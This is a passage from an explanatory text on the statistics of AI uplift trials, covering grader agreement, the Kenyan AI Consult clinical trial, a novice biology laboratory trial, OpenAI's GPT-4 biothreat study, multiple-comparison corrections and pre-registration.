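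The best defence is to grade the decision rather than the prose. Graders can check whether the plan includes the right drug at the right dose, and deduct marks for harmful or irrelevant suggestions. A fixed template or a word limit also helps. Adjusting scores for length after the trial is riskier, because AI may have lengthened an answer by adding something useful, and the adjustment would remove that benefit too.

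Researchers should also check whether graders agree with one another. Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when most work gets the same mark. If two graders each approve 80 per cent of plans at random, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Raw agreement can make graders look more reliable than they are. If graders agree on 74 per cent of the plans but would agree on 68 per cent by chance, their kappa is (0.74 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

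Unreliable grading usually makes real effects look smaller and so harder to detect. Suppose graders approve 80 per cent of the good plans and 20 per cent of the bad ones. If AI raises the true share of good plans by 10 points, the share they approve rises by only (0.8 − 0.2) × 10 = 6 points. Using several graders reduces random errors like these, but not a bias they all share, such as a preference for polished writing. Two graders with the same bias may agree almost perfectly.

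### AI Consult in Kenya

A trial in Kenya used expert graders and also tracked patients' outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called AI Consult at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. As an officer types notes into the electronic record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks them and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice where it finds a problem. The officer can ignore the signal and the advice. The control group used the same record system with AI Consult switched off.

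The trial randomised clinical officers, assigning 52 to AI Consult and 51 to the control condition. Randomising patients instead would have meant switching the tool on and off for the same officer, who could have applied its advice from one patient to the next. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis included 9,347.

The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unexpected need for higher-level care, and safety problems ranging from a missed diagnosis to death. Research assistants who did not know the officers' assignments phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then independently judged each reported event from summaries that concealed the assignment. They discussed any disagreement, and a third physician decided if they could not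 settle it.

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The results below are odds ratios, where the odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with AI Consult.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
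| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Starting treatment for high blood pressure | 0.68 | 0.37 to 1.23 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospitalisation or death within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

The notes were clearly better, but this is weaker evidence of better care than it seems. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the panel was sometimes grading text that GPT-4o had helped to write. Agweyu and colleagues report concealing the assignment when the panel judged treatment failures, but do not report doing so for the notes. Even if the assignment was concealed, a physician might have recognised the model's style or preferred it.

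Some decisions probably did change. Antibiotic costs fell by about 15 cents per patient, and the model cost 4 cents per patient to run. But Agweyu and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, and they found no significant difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly.

### Did treatment failures rise or fall?

Press reports of the trial seem to contradict one another because some use the paper's raw failure rates and another uses its adjusted result. The raw rates were 2.2 per cent with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients) and 2.0 per cent without it (94 of 4,654). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI Consult. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, a story from the American broadcaster NPR, describes this as a 23 per cent decrease.

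Adjustment can reverse the direction because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients were in the AI group and 24 in the control group. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI cuts failures by a quarter at both of two clinics:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
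| Clinic with healthier patients | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 60 of 3,000 (2%) |
| Both clinics | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

AI looks slightly harmful overall because most of its patients were at the clinic where more people fail anyway. In the real trial, the estimate favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each estimate was very imprecise. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but its interval runs from a 45 per cent reduction in the odds of failure to an 8 per cent increase, so the trial did not establish whether failures went up or down.

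Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That is fair in absolute terms, because only about 20 patients in 1,000 had a treatment failure. But the relative benefit could be larger. The interval includes a one-third reduction in failures, which would be an excellent result for 4 cents a patient.

The main analysis excluded 254 visits for protocol breaches, split almost evenly between the groups, although Agweyu and colleagues call it intention-to-treat. They also lost track of 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. These are small fractions of the sample, but there were only 196 failures in total, so the estimate could shift noticeably if many of the missing patients had failed.

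### Why the trial would need 139,000 patients

Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works for PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, told NPR that treatment failures are "just too rare in primary care". He estimated that about 139,000 people would be needed to detect a meaningful difference.

A group of 4,650 patients with a failure rate of 2 per cent would be expected to have 93 failures. Chance makes the difference between two such groups vary by about 14 failures (one standard deviation), before any allowance for clustering by clinical officer. An AI that prevented one failure in eight would prevent about 12, which is within that variation. The planners had designed the trial to detect a fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, which would have required AI Consult to prevent half of all failures.

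Mateen did not define a meaningful difference in the interview. With the planners' allowance for clustering, a trial of 139,000 patients would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2 per cent to 1.75 per cent, which would mean preventing one failure in eight. Agweyu and colleagues give a similar figure of more than 100,000 for detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation and death, and they decided not to extend the trial.

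Even a useful tool would probably have only a small effect on patients. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients have a treatment failure, and a better decision at the first visit could have prevented ten of those failures. If the model spots seven of the ten problems, the officer acts on four of those seven and the new treatment works for three of the four, failures fall from 20 to 17. The panel's review of 1,000 red alerts suggests that much of the benefit is lost when officers decide whether to act. The physicians rated about 92 per cent of the advice as safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only 19.5 per cent of cases and partly in another 57.3 per cent.

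### Close outcomes and distant ones

A trial needs few people to detect a change in outcomes close to the AI's output, because these respond strongly, but the change may not matter to anyone. More distant outcomes do matter, but many things besides the AI influence them. An earlier study of nearly the same tool also found a clearer effect on close outcomes than on distant ones. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covered 39,849 visits to Penda clinics, and clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. However, Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that patients' own accounts of their health did not differ significantly.

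Two explanations fit both Kenyan studies. Better decisions may have helped patients by an amount too small to detect, or the graders may have been rewarding improvements on paper that made no difference to patients. More grading of the same kind can't show which explanation is right.

Researchers can do better by choosing a proxy whose link to the final result doesn't depend on the AI. If earlier trials have shown that a drug prevents strokes, the share of eligible patients who get the drug is a good proxy, no matter how the clinician decided to prescribe it. Agweyu and colleagues measured several such outcomes, including treatment for high blood pressure and referrals for malnourished children, and found no significant improvement in any. The intervals were wide, but these results make it harder to justify optimism based on the better notes.

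Another option is to study people for whom the final outcome is more common. If 20 per cent of patients would have a treatment failure, preventing one in eight of those failures would mean about 116 fewer in a group of 4,650, compared with chance variation of about 39. The finding would apply to sicker patients and might not hold for a child with a cold.

Learning is easier to measure, because researchers can take the AI away and test people again. Few workplace trials do this, and the Kenyan trial's outcomes did not include how well officers diagnosed without AI Consult after months of using it, though Agweyu and colleagues say that relying on such a tool could erode clinicians' skills. A clinic network might reasonably pay 4 cents a patient for better notes before anyone knows the effect on recovery. But if it also plans to hire less experienced officers because it expects the software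 to catch their mistakes, it needs to know how well those officers work when the software is unavailable.

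## Sample size and rare successes: the biology laboratory trial

The Kenyan trial enrolled more than 9,000 patients but recorded too few treatment failures to show whether AI Consult prevented any. Trials of dangerous skills are usually far smaller, and their most important outcome may be a rare success. In a trial of AI help with laboratory biology, only nine of 153 novices achieved the primary outcome, and the difference between the groups was not significant. With so few successes, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI help had no effect.

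### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, reports a trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Participants had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, and 81 per cent were undergraduates. The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

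The trial had five tasks: pipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production together model the core of reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The primary outcome was success at all three. Participants worked with low-risk materials and a harmless virus. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked.

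The 76 controls had the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The other 77 participants had the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the usual safety classifiers. Before assignment, everyone took the same four-hour course on using AI, so the training could not favour one group.

Two new models came out during the trial. The team gave the whole AI group access to GPT-5 from the 28th session and to Claude Opus 4.1 from the 35th, so the trial estimated the effect of access to the best public models of that summer.

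### An assignment that anyone can audit

A computer generates random assignments from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same assignments. An experimenter who could choose the seed might try several and keep the one that put the most promising people in the AI group. To rule this out, Hong and colleagues took the seed from random numbers that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes at set times, and registered in advance which times they would use. An independent statistician made the draw. Nobody could know the numbers beforehand, and an auditor can rerun the program to check the result.

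Participants knew which group they were in, but the assessors did not. Each participant labelled samples with a secret code. Two coordinators, who knew the assignments but took no part in assessment or analysis, collected the samples. The assessors received them in batches that mixed both groups, so neither the label nor the arrival time revealed the group. The pass marks also depended mostly on instrument readings, so assessors had less need to use their own judgement than they would when grading an essay or a treatment plan.

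### What the trial found

The risk ratio in this table is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it:

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
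| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

The primary result is four successes in the AI group against five in the control group, so two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial, also explains how much one or two lucky participants matter.

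Hong and colleagues named the primary outcome before the trial began. They had planned to use a z-test, which relies on an approximation that is inaccurate when successes are few. Before learning who was in which group, they switched to Fisher's exact test, which works like the reshuffling in the six-person example. If AI made no difference to anyone, random assignment would put four or more of the nine successes in the AI group 76 per cent of the time (P = 0.759).

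The individual tasks were planned secondary outcomes. Cell culture came closest to significance, with P = 0.059 in a one-sided test (for a benefit only). A two-sided P value would be roughly twice as large. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, in a planned but exploratory analysis. Among the 128 people who met the attendance rule, the difference in cell culture was significant (P = 0.025), but this per-protocol comparison has the weakness already described.

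### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Let p₁ be the true success rate without AI, p₂ the true rate with it, and n the number of people in each group.

1. The standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n).
2. At a one-sided significance level of 5 per cent, the observed difference is significant only if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors.
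3. The observed difference varies around the true one. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing the threshold, the true difference must be another 1.282 standard errors above it.
4. The true difference must therefore equal 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

n = 2.927² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

From pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 per cent of controls and 40.4 per cent of AI users to complete the core tasks. This gives:

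n = 8.57 × (0.153 + 0.241)/0.216² ≈ 72 people per group

Their own figure was about 75, which a slightly different version of the formula produces, and they recruited enough people to meet it. But only 6.6 per cent of controls succeeded. To detect a doubling from there, to 13.2 per cent, the trial would have needed:

n = 8.57 × (0.062 + 0.115)/0.066² ≈ 347 people per group

The formula simplifies to n = 8.57 × (3/p − 5) for any doubling from p to 2p. When successes are rare, halving the starting rate roughly doubles the sample needed. Detecting a doubling from 1 per cent would take more than 2,500 people per group.

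The planners expected 53 per cent of controls to succeed at cell culture, 58.5 per cent at cloning and 42 per cent at virus production. The actual rates were 55.3, 18.4 and 11.8 per cent. Requiring success at all three made the outcome rarer still. If success at each task had been independent of the others, only 0.553 × 0.184 × 0.118 = 1.2 per cent of controls would have managed all three. The actual rate was higher because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks, and because nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture.

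After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated its power using the control group's actual success rate. It had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 12.4 per cent) and about a 73 per cent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to 17.5 per cent). These figures may be too high, because Fisher's test is strict when counts are small. Working through the possible results for an odds ratio of 2 gives the test a power of only about 25 per cent.

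With five successes among the controls, the AI group would have needed 13 to reach significance, or 2.6 times the controls' rate. So if AI had truly doubled the success rate, the trial would usually have missed the effect, and would usually have overestimated it when it did detect it. Small trials generally have this problem, which is a reason to distrust their most striking results as well as their null ones.

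### The forecasts were wrong too

The planners were not alone in their optimism. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted the success rates before seeing the results. The last column applies the formula to each pair of rates:

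| Source of the figures | Internet only | With AI | People needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 72 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 115 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 278 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 385 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | |

The superforecasters came closest, but Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between the groups of forecasters are noisy. The virologists, who know the work best, overestimated the novices most, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners.

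If any of these groups of forecasters had been exactly right, a trial of 153 people would still have been too small for 90 per cent power. The forecasts came too late to help the planners, because Active Site approached the forecasting team only in August 2025, when the trial was well under way. Collecting forecasts before fixing the sample size takes little effort compared with eight weeks in a laboratory, and a trial that looks large enough even under the most pessimistic forecast is much less likely to turn out too small.

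### What a null result rules out

"No significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with large effects. The interval for the primary outcome runs from a risk ratio of 0.24 to one of 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times the controls' rate. The P value of 0.759 is the probability of data at least this extreme if AI had no effect, not the probability that AI had no effect.

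To show that an effect is negligible, researchers have to say in advance what size of effect would matter and then collect enough data for the interval to exclude it. The interval in this trial excludes a tripling of the success rate but not a 50 per cent increase, so the trial shows that the effect is negligible only if a 50 per cent increase would not matter.

The effects that the interval rules out also depend on whether they are measured in percentage points or as ratios. In points, the interval runs from −9.9 to 6.9, which excludes both the 21.6-point rise that the planners expected and the 15-point rise in the forecasters' medians. As a ratio, the planners expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.15, and the forecasters' medians imply 2.25. Both ratios are inside the interval. The experts were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI, but they may have been right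 about how much AI multiplies the success rate.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. That conclusion is fair if a substantial increase means 10 or 20 more successes per 100 people, but it goes too far if a doubling also counts, as it presumably would for someone worried about how many people could make a virus.

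### Counting the steps along the way

A participant who stops one step short of success and one who never starts both score zero on the primary outcome, so recording how far people got gives more information. Hong and colleagues had planned an intermediate milestone for each task except pipetting. The AI group did better on three of these four milestones and almost as well on the fourth, for virus production (13.0 per cent against 13.2). None of the differences was significant.

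An exploratory analysis then divided the same four tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except final success at cloning. If the steps were independent and AI made no difference, the AI group would lead on at least 21 of them only about five times in a million. But the steps are not independent, because someone who never starts a task also fails every later step in it. A lead at the first step therefore tends to persist to the last.

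Hong and colleagues therefore fitted an ordinal model to each task, which uses the furthest step each person reached:

log-odds of reaching step k or beyond = cₖ + d × (1 if AI, 0 if not)

Here cₖ reflects how hard step k is to reach, and d is the effect of AI. Each person counts once per task, so one early lead isn't treated as several pieces of evidence. Under this model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

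The drawback is the assumption that d is the same at every step. In cloning, the AI group was ahead until the last step and then fell behind. AI may help people begin a procedure more than it helps them finish, and a single d would average over that difference. The difference matters for a misuse assessment because a person has to finish making a virus before they can do harm with it.

Steps also need accurate scoring. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, November 2026) re-examined the stage of the cloning task at which participants had to choose the right materials. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 AI users as having requested the right ones, but many had requested several possibilities at once, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. The re-analysis found that only 29 used materials and a method that could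 have worked, and 12 succeeded.

This changes the apparent cause of failure. On the original count, 12 of the 56 people who chose correctly (21 per cent) went on to succeed, which suggests that poor technique was the main problem. On the new count, it is 12 of 29 (41 per cent), and bad choices account for many of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice. However, they re-scored only the AI group, so their figures help explain the failures but don't show how the comparison with the controls would change.

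Participants' impressions fit this account. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users came to think the models helped them less, while controls became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Heavier AI users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, but this comparison isn't randomised because participants chose how much to use AI.

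### Pooling the five tasks

After the trial, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which they had not planned. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible effects, each with a probability (the prior), and uses the data to revise those probabilities. It can therefore give a probability that AI helped, which a P value cannot. In essence, the model is:

log-odds that person i succeeds at task t = aₜ + bₜ × (1 if AI, 0 if not) + sᵢ

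Here aₜ reflects how easy the task is, sᵢ is the person's general skill and bₜ is the effect of AI on that task. The model is hierarchical, which means that it treats the five effects as drawn from one common distribution and estimates that distribution's mean and spread from the data. An imprecise estimate for one task then moves towards the average for all of them. In the simplest version of this calculation, the task's own estimate gets the weight

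w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across tasks and SE is the standard error of the task's own estimate. The average effect gets the remaining weight, 1 − w.

Suppose AI adds 6 points on the average task and τ is 5 points. On one task, AI appears to lower success by 3 points, with a standard error of 10. Then w = 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, and the revised estimate is (0.2 × −3) + (0.8 × 6) = 4.2 points. The estimate changes from a harm to a benefit mostly because of the results on other tasks.

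The real data showed a similar change. For completing the core tasks, the raw risk ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate was 1.32, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.69 to 2.35. For a "typical" task of this kind that was not in the trial, the model gave a ratio of 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps. The upper limit of 2.62 matches the one for the primary outcome by coincidence, as the two intervals describe different things.

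Pooling makes sense only if the tasks are alike enough for one to provide evidence about another. Pipetting depends on careful hands, whereas much of cloning is working out what to use, and the AI models helped with some kinds of problem more than others. Five tasks are also too few to show much about how the effects of AI vary from task to task, so the result depends partly on the prior. Hong and colleagues chose among four versions of their statistical model by checking how well each predicted data it had not used. The best version did only slightly better than one without pooling. The four versions gave broadly similar overall estimates but disagreed about individual tasks.

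The tasks also depended on one another. Among people who succeeded at cell culture, 14 of 53 AI users (26 per cent) and 9 of 42 controls (21 per cent) went on to succeed at virus production. If both rates had been 21 per cent, the AI group would still have led by about 3 points at virus production, because more of its members had succeeded at cell culture. Nearly half of its 6-point lead on that task may therefore repeat evidence already in the model from the cell culture results.

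A modest benefit remains the best guess. The pooled estimate, the steps and the cell culture result all point to one, though they come from the same 153 people and partly from the same successes. A trial can also get more information from few people by giving each person more tasks. In the online biology study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten participants without a science background worked through several sets of questions over two months.

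### A pilot built to describe

At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus OpenAI's model o1 (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). The task was to make bacteria produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five AI users completed all three days, compared with one of the five controls.

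If those four successes were reassigned at random, the AI group would get three or more of them 26 per cent of the time. With one success among the controls, the difference would have been significant only if all five AI users had succeeded. The AI group's lead also depends on what counts as success. A final chemical test was supposed to confirm that the protein was there, and after two attempts it did so for three AI users and two controls. Experts had helped participants in either group who got stuck, so the results don't show what people could do without a human teacher.

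None of this undermines the position of Romero-Severson and colleagues, who argue for "description over power". They think that people and circumstances vary too much for formal tests of uplift to make sense, and that researchers should watch closely and record where AI helps or misleads. Their best observation came from an earlier version of the study, in which a model that could see and talk kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Comparing success rates would not have revealed this mistake, which also suggests that safeguards might work if applied to instructions for specific equipment.

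The argument is persuasive about what to record, but a trial still needs enough participants. Without a control group of reasonable size, an observer who sees a novice succeed with AI can't tell whether the novice would have succeeded anyway. Hong and colleagues kept chat logs and notebooks in a trial 15 times as large, and those records made the later reanalysis possible.

Romero-Severson and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for sample size: divide 1 by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For a determined attacker with a 1 per cent chance of giving up, that means about 100 people in the AI group, to catch uplift that happens about 1 per cent of the time. But the chance that an attacker gives up differs from the chance that AI helps. Even if an event happens to 1 person in 100, a group of 100 has only a 63 per cent chance of including at least one case.

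They also recommend choosing tasks that almost nobody in the control group can do, or making an easier task harder with tight deadlines or missing materials. This works well if AI lets people do things they otherwise couldn't. If no controls succeed and 10 per cent of AI users do, the formula gives about 77 people per group, which is what Hong and colleagues had. The approach works badly if AI only multiplies a small chance of success, because detecting a doubling from 1 per cent takes 2,500 people.

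Researchers rarely know beforehand which of these to expect, but they can at least measure how often people succeed without AI. Five controls are too few for that, because one success in five is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 72 per cent. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots. In a pilot of forty people with only the internet, an average of seven or eight would have succeeded if the planners' 18.8 per cent had been right, and two or three at the rate the trial found. Such a pilot would have used about a quarter as many people as the trial, and would probably have shown that the trial needed to be several times larger or have an easier primary outcome.

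## Pre-registration, multiple outcomes and reporting

In the biology laboratory trial, the researchers named their primary outcome before the trial began. If they had chosen it afterwards, they could have presented the significant result for cell culture among people with good attendance as their main finding. Trials of AI offer many such choices, because researchers can measure speed, accuracy and completeness, split the participants into experts and novices, and test several models or prompts.

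### How many comparisons produce false findings

Suppose a trial tests two models on beginners and on experts, and measures five outcomes. That makes 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 comparisons. If AI has no effect on anything, each comparison still has a 5 per cent chance of reaching significance. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

In real trials, people who score well on one outcome tend to score well on others. This correlation usually lowers the 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive, but the expected number of false positives is still 20 × 0.05 = 1.

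The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests and a threshold of 0.05, a result has to reach P < 0.0025. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, 20 × 0.0025 = 5 per cent, however the tests are related. If the tests are strongly correlated, the correction is stricter than it needs to be.

A false-discovery-rate correction instead limits the expected share of false findings among those that researchers declare significant. The usual version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the P values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a threshold of k × 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. The largest P value at or below its threshold counts as significant, along with all the smaller ones. Suppose five outcomes give P values of 0.008, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. Bonferroni sets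 a threshold of 0.01 for each, so only the smallest passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. The false-discovery-rate correction suits researchers who are screening many outcomes for ones worth studying further and can tolerate a few false findings.

Either correction makes real effects harder to detect, which is a serious drawback when the trial is testing whether a model is dangerous.

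### OpenAI's study of GPT-4 and biological threats

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 students and 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone answered five written questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. Graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the study is now of interest mainly for its statistics.

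| Mean gain with GPT-4, out of 10 | Experts | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The two columns aren't comparable, because the experts had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals.

OpenAI also measured innovation, time and self-rated difficulty. It tested five measures on five tasks in two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction therefore lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. None of the differences was significant after correction, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". It added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only test.

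With 25 people per group, such a correction makes real effects much easier to miss. If GPT-4 truly raised scores by 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, a single one-sided test at 0.05 would have about a 21 per cent chance of missing it, and a test at 0.001 about a 77 per cent chance. In exchange, the correction cuts the risk of a false alarm on each comparison from 5 to 0.1 per cent. If an effect of this size and no effect were equally likely beforehand, the correction would be worthwhile only if a false alarm were more than about 11 times as bad as a miss, since (77 − 21)/(5 − 0.1) = 11.4. OpenAI, however, wanted a "tripwire" for dangerous models and acknowledged that false negatives could be much worse than false positives.

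The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI should not have corrected for multiple comparisons at all. He wrote that the Bonferroni correction guards against searching many unrelated results for a significant one, but this study had one obvious question: whether a language model makes people more accurate. He added that no study can prove the absence of an effect, especially one with 25 people per group, and called for a larger trial with a single pre-registered test.

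Marcus was right that the result gave little reassurance, because a non-significant test sets no upper limit on the effect. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also thought that OpenAI and researchers at RAND might have overstated their results. The RAND researchers had concluded from a study of attack planning that language models did not increase the risk.

Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He compared GPT-4 helping experts to reach a high score on all five tasks to five coin tosses landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so if chance put the better ones in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on all five. He also singled out the formulation task, where four of 25 experts reached a high score with GPT-4 and one of 25 did without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, random assignment would still put at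 least four of those five successes in the GPT-4 group 17 per cent of the time. He also chose the most striking of five tasks, and a correction for multiple comparisons is meant to guard against that kind of selection.

The dispute depends on whether OpenAI chose total accuracy as its main measure beforehand, and its report doesn't mention pre-registration. Total accuracy is the natural choice, but OpenAI could also have used completeness, or separate results for experts and students. That makes about four obvious tests, for which the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0125, so a P value of 0.04 would no longer be significant. OpenAI didn't give the exact P value for total accuracy.

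The 2025 laboratory trial tested whether people could do the work, whereas OpenAI's earlier study tested whether they could find information. The trial also had a registered analysis plan and one primary outcome. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend first describing the risk explicitly, such as who the attacker is and what they are trying to do, and then defining uplift based on that description. They also recommend recording the number and type of mistakes people make at each stage. Both recommendations are compatible with a single primary outcome, because the description of the risk can determine which outcome is primary and the other measures can help explain the result.

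### What pre-registration fixes

Even a trial with one outcome leaves the analyst with choices. The analyst has to decide whether to include people who never opened the chatbot, whether to use hours or the logarithm of hours, and whether to include sessions from before the provider updated the model. These three two-way choices give eight possible analyses, so a researcher who tries them all and reports the best has run eight tests rather than one.

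A pre-registration is a dated public record of the design and analysis, which researchers file before they see the data. It works only if it is specific. If researchers write only that they will "test whether AI improves performance", they can still choose any of the eight analyses. They can settle the details in a separate statistical analysis plan, which specifies the exact test, the exclusions, the adjustments and the treatment of missing data. They can file this plan after the trial has started, as long as nobody involved has seen the results by group. This lets them plan for problems that only appear during a trial, such as a high dropout rate.

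The pre-registered plan for a trial of AI also needs to state what the researchers will do if the provider changes or withdraws the model. They might stop recruitment, or analyse the data from before and after the change separately. Without a rule set in advance, they could decide after seeing which version gave the better result.

Pre-registration doesn't force researchers to follow the plan. Kelly and colleagues ask them to record and justify each deviation when it happens, and to report both analyses if they change the primary outcome. Pre-registration also doesn't improve a poor measure. A company that runs three trials can still publish only the favourable one, although a public registry would show that the other two existed.

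### Thirty-three guidelines

Kelly and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to turn such advice into a standard for trials of AI. Their 33 guidelines fall roughly into four groups:

| Stage | Guidelines | What they cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 10 | Pre-registration, how AI is expected to help and how that could fail, random assignment, target population, eligibility and setting, baseline data, pilot tests, stratification, matching interfaces, ethics |
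| Running the trial | 9 | Participant quality, compliance, effort, blinding and grading, interviews and chat logs, consistent scoring, data linkage, participant management, live monitoring |
| Analysis | 7 | Strength of evidence, effect sizes with intervals, practical importance, subgroups, sample size, one primary outcome, robustness checks |
| Reporting | 7 | Data for later pooling, limits on generalising, accessible summaries, informative titles, harms, shared data and code, funding and conflicts of interest |

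They also define four levels of transparency, and think that researchers should make stronger claims only as they reach higher levels.

1. Disclosure: the researchers state whether they followed each practice, such as pre-registration, and how.
2. Sharing: they put the data, code and materials where others can get them.
3. Verification: an independent party confirms that the materials are complete and that the code produces the published results.
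4. Repeatability: independent researchers rerun the same analysis, try other reasonable analyses of the same data, and repeat the trial with new people.

Studies from the social and behavioural sciences suggest that the fourth level matters. Kelly and colleagues cite one in which 74 per cent of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34 per cent closely matched its estimate. In another, replications typically found effects less than half as large as the originals.

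A trial of an AI model is hard to repeat once the provider has withdrawn the model. The team has to test a newer model on new participants, and if the result differs, nobody can tell whether the participants, the model or chance was responsible. Models that anyone can download and keep avoid this problem, but they may not be the ones people are most worried about.

Following the guidelines is a lot of work for a small research team, and Kelly and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether doing so leads to better trials.

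### Testing the 0.005 threshold

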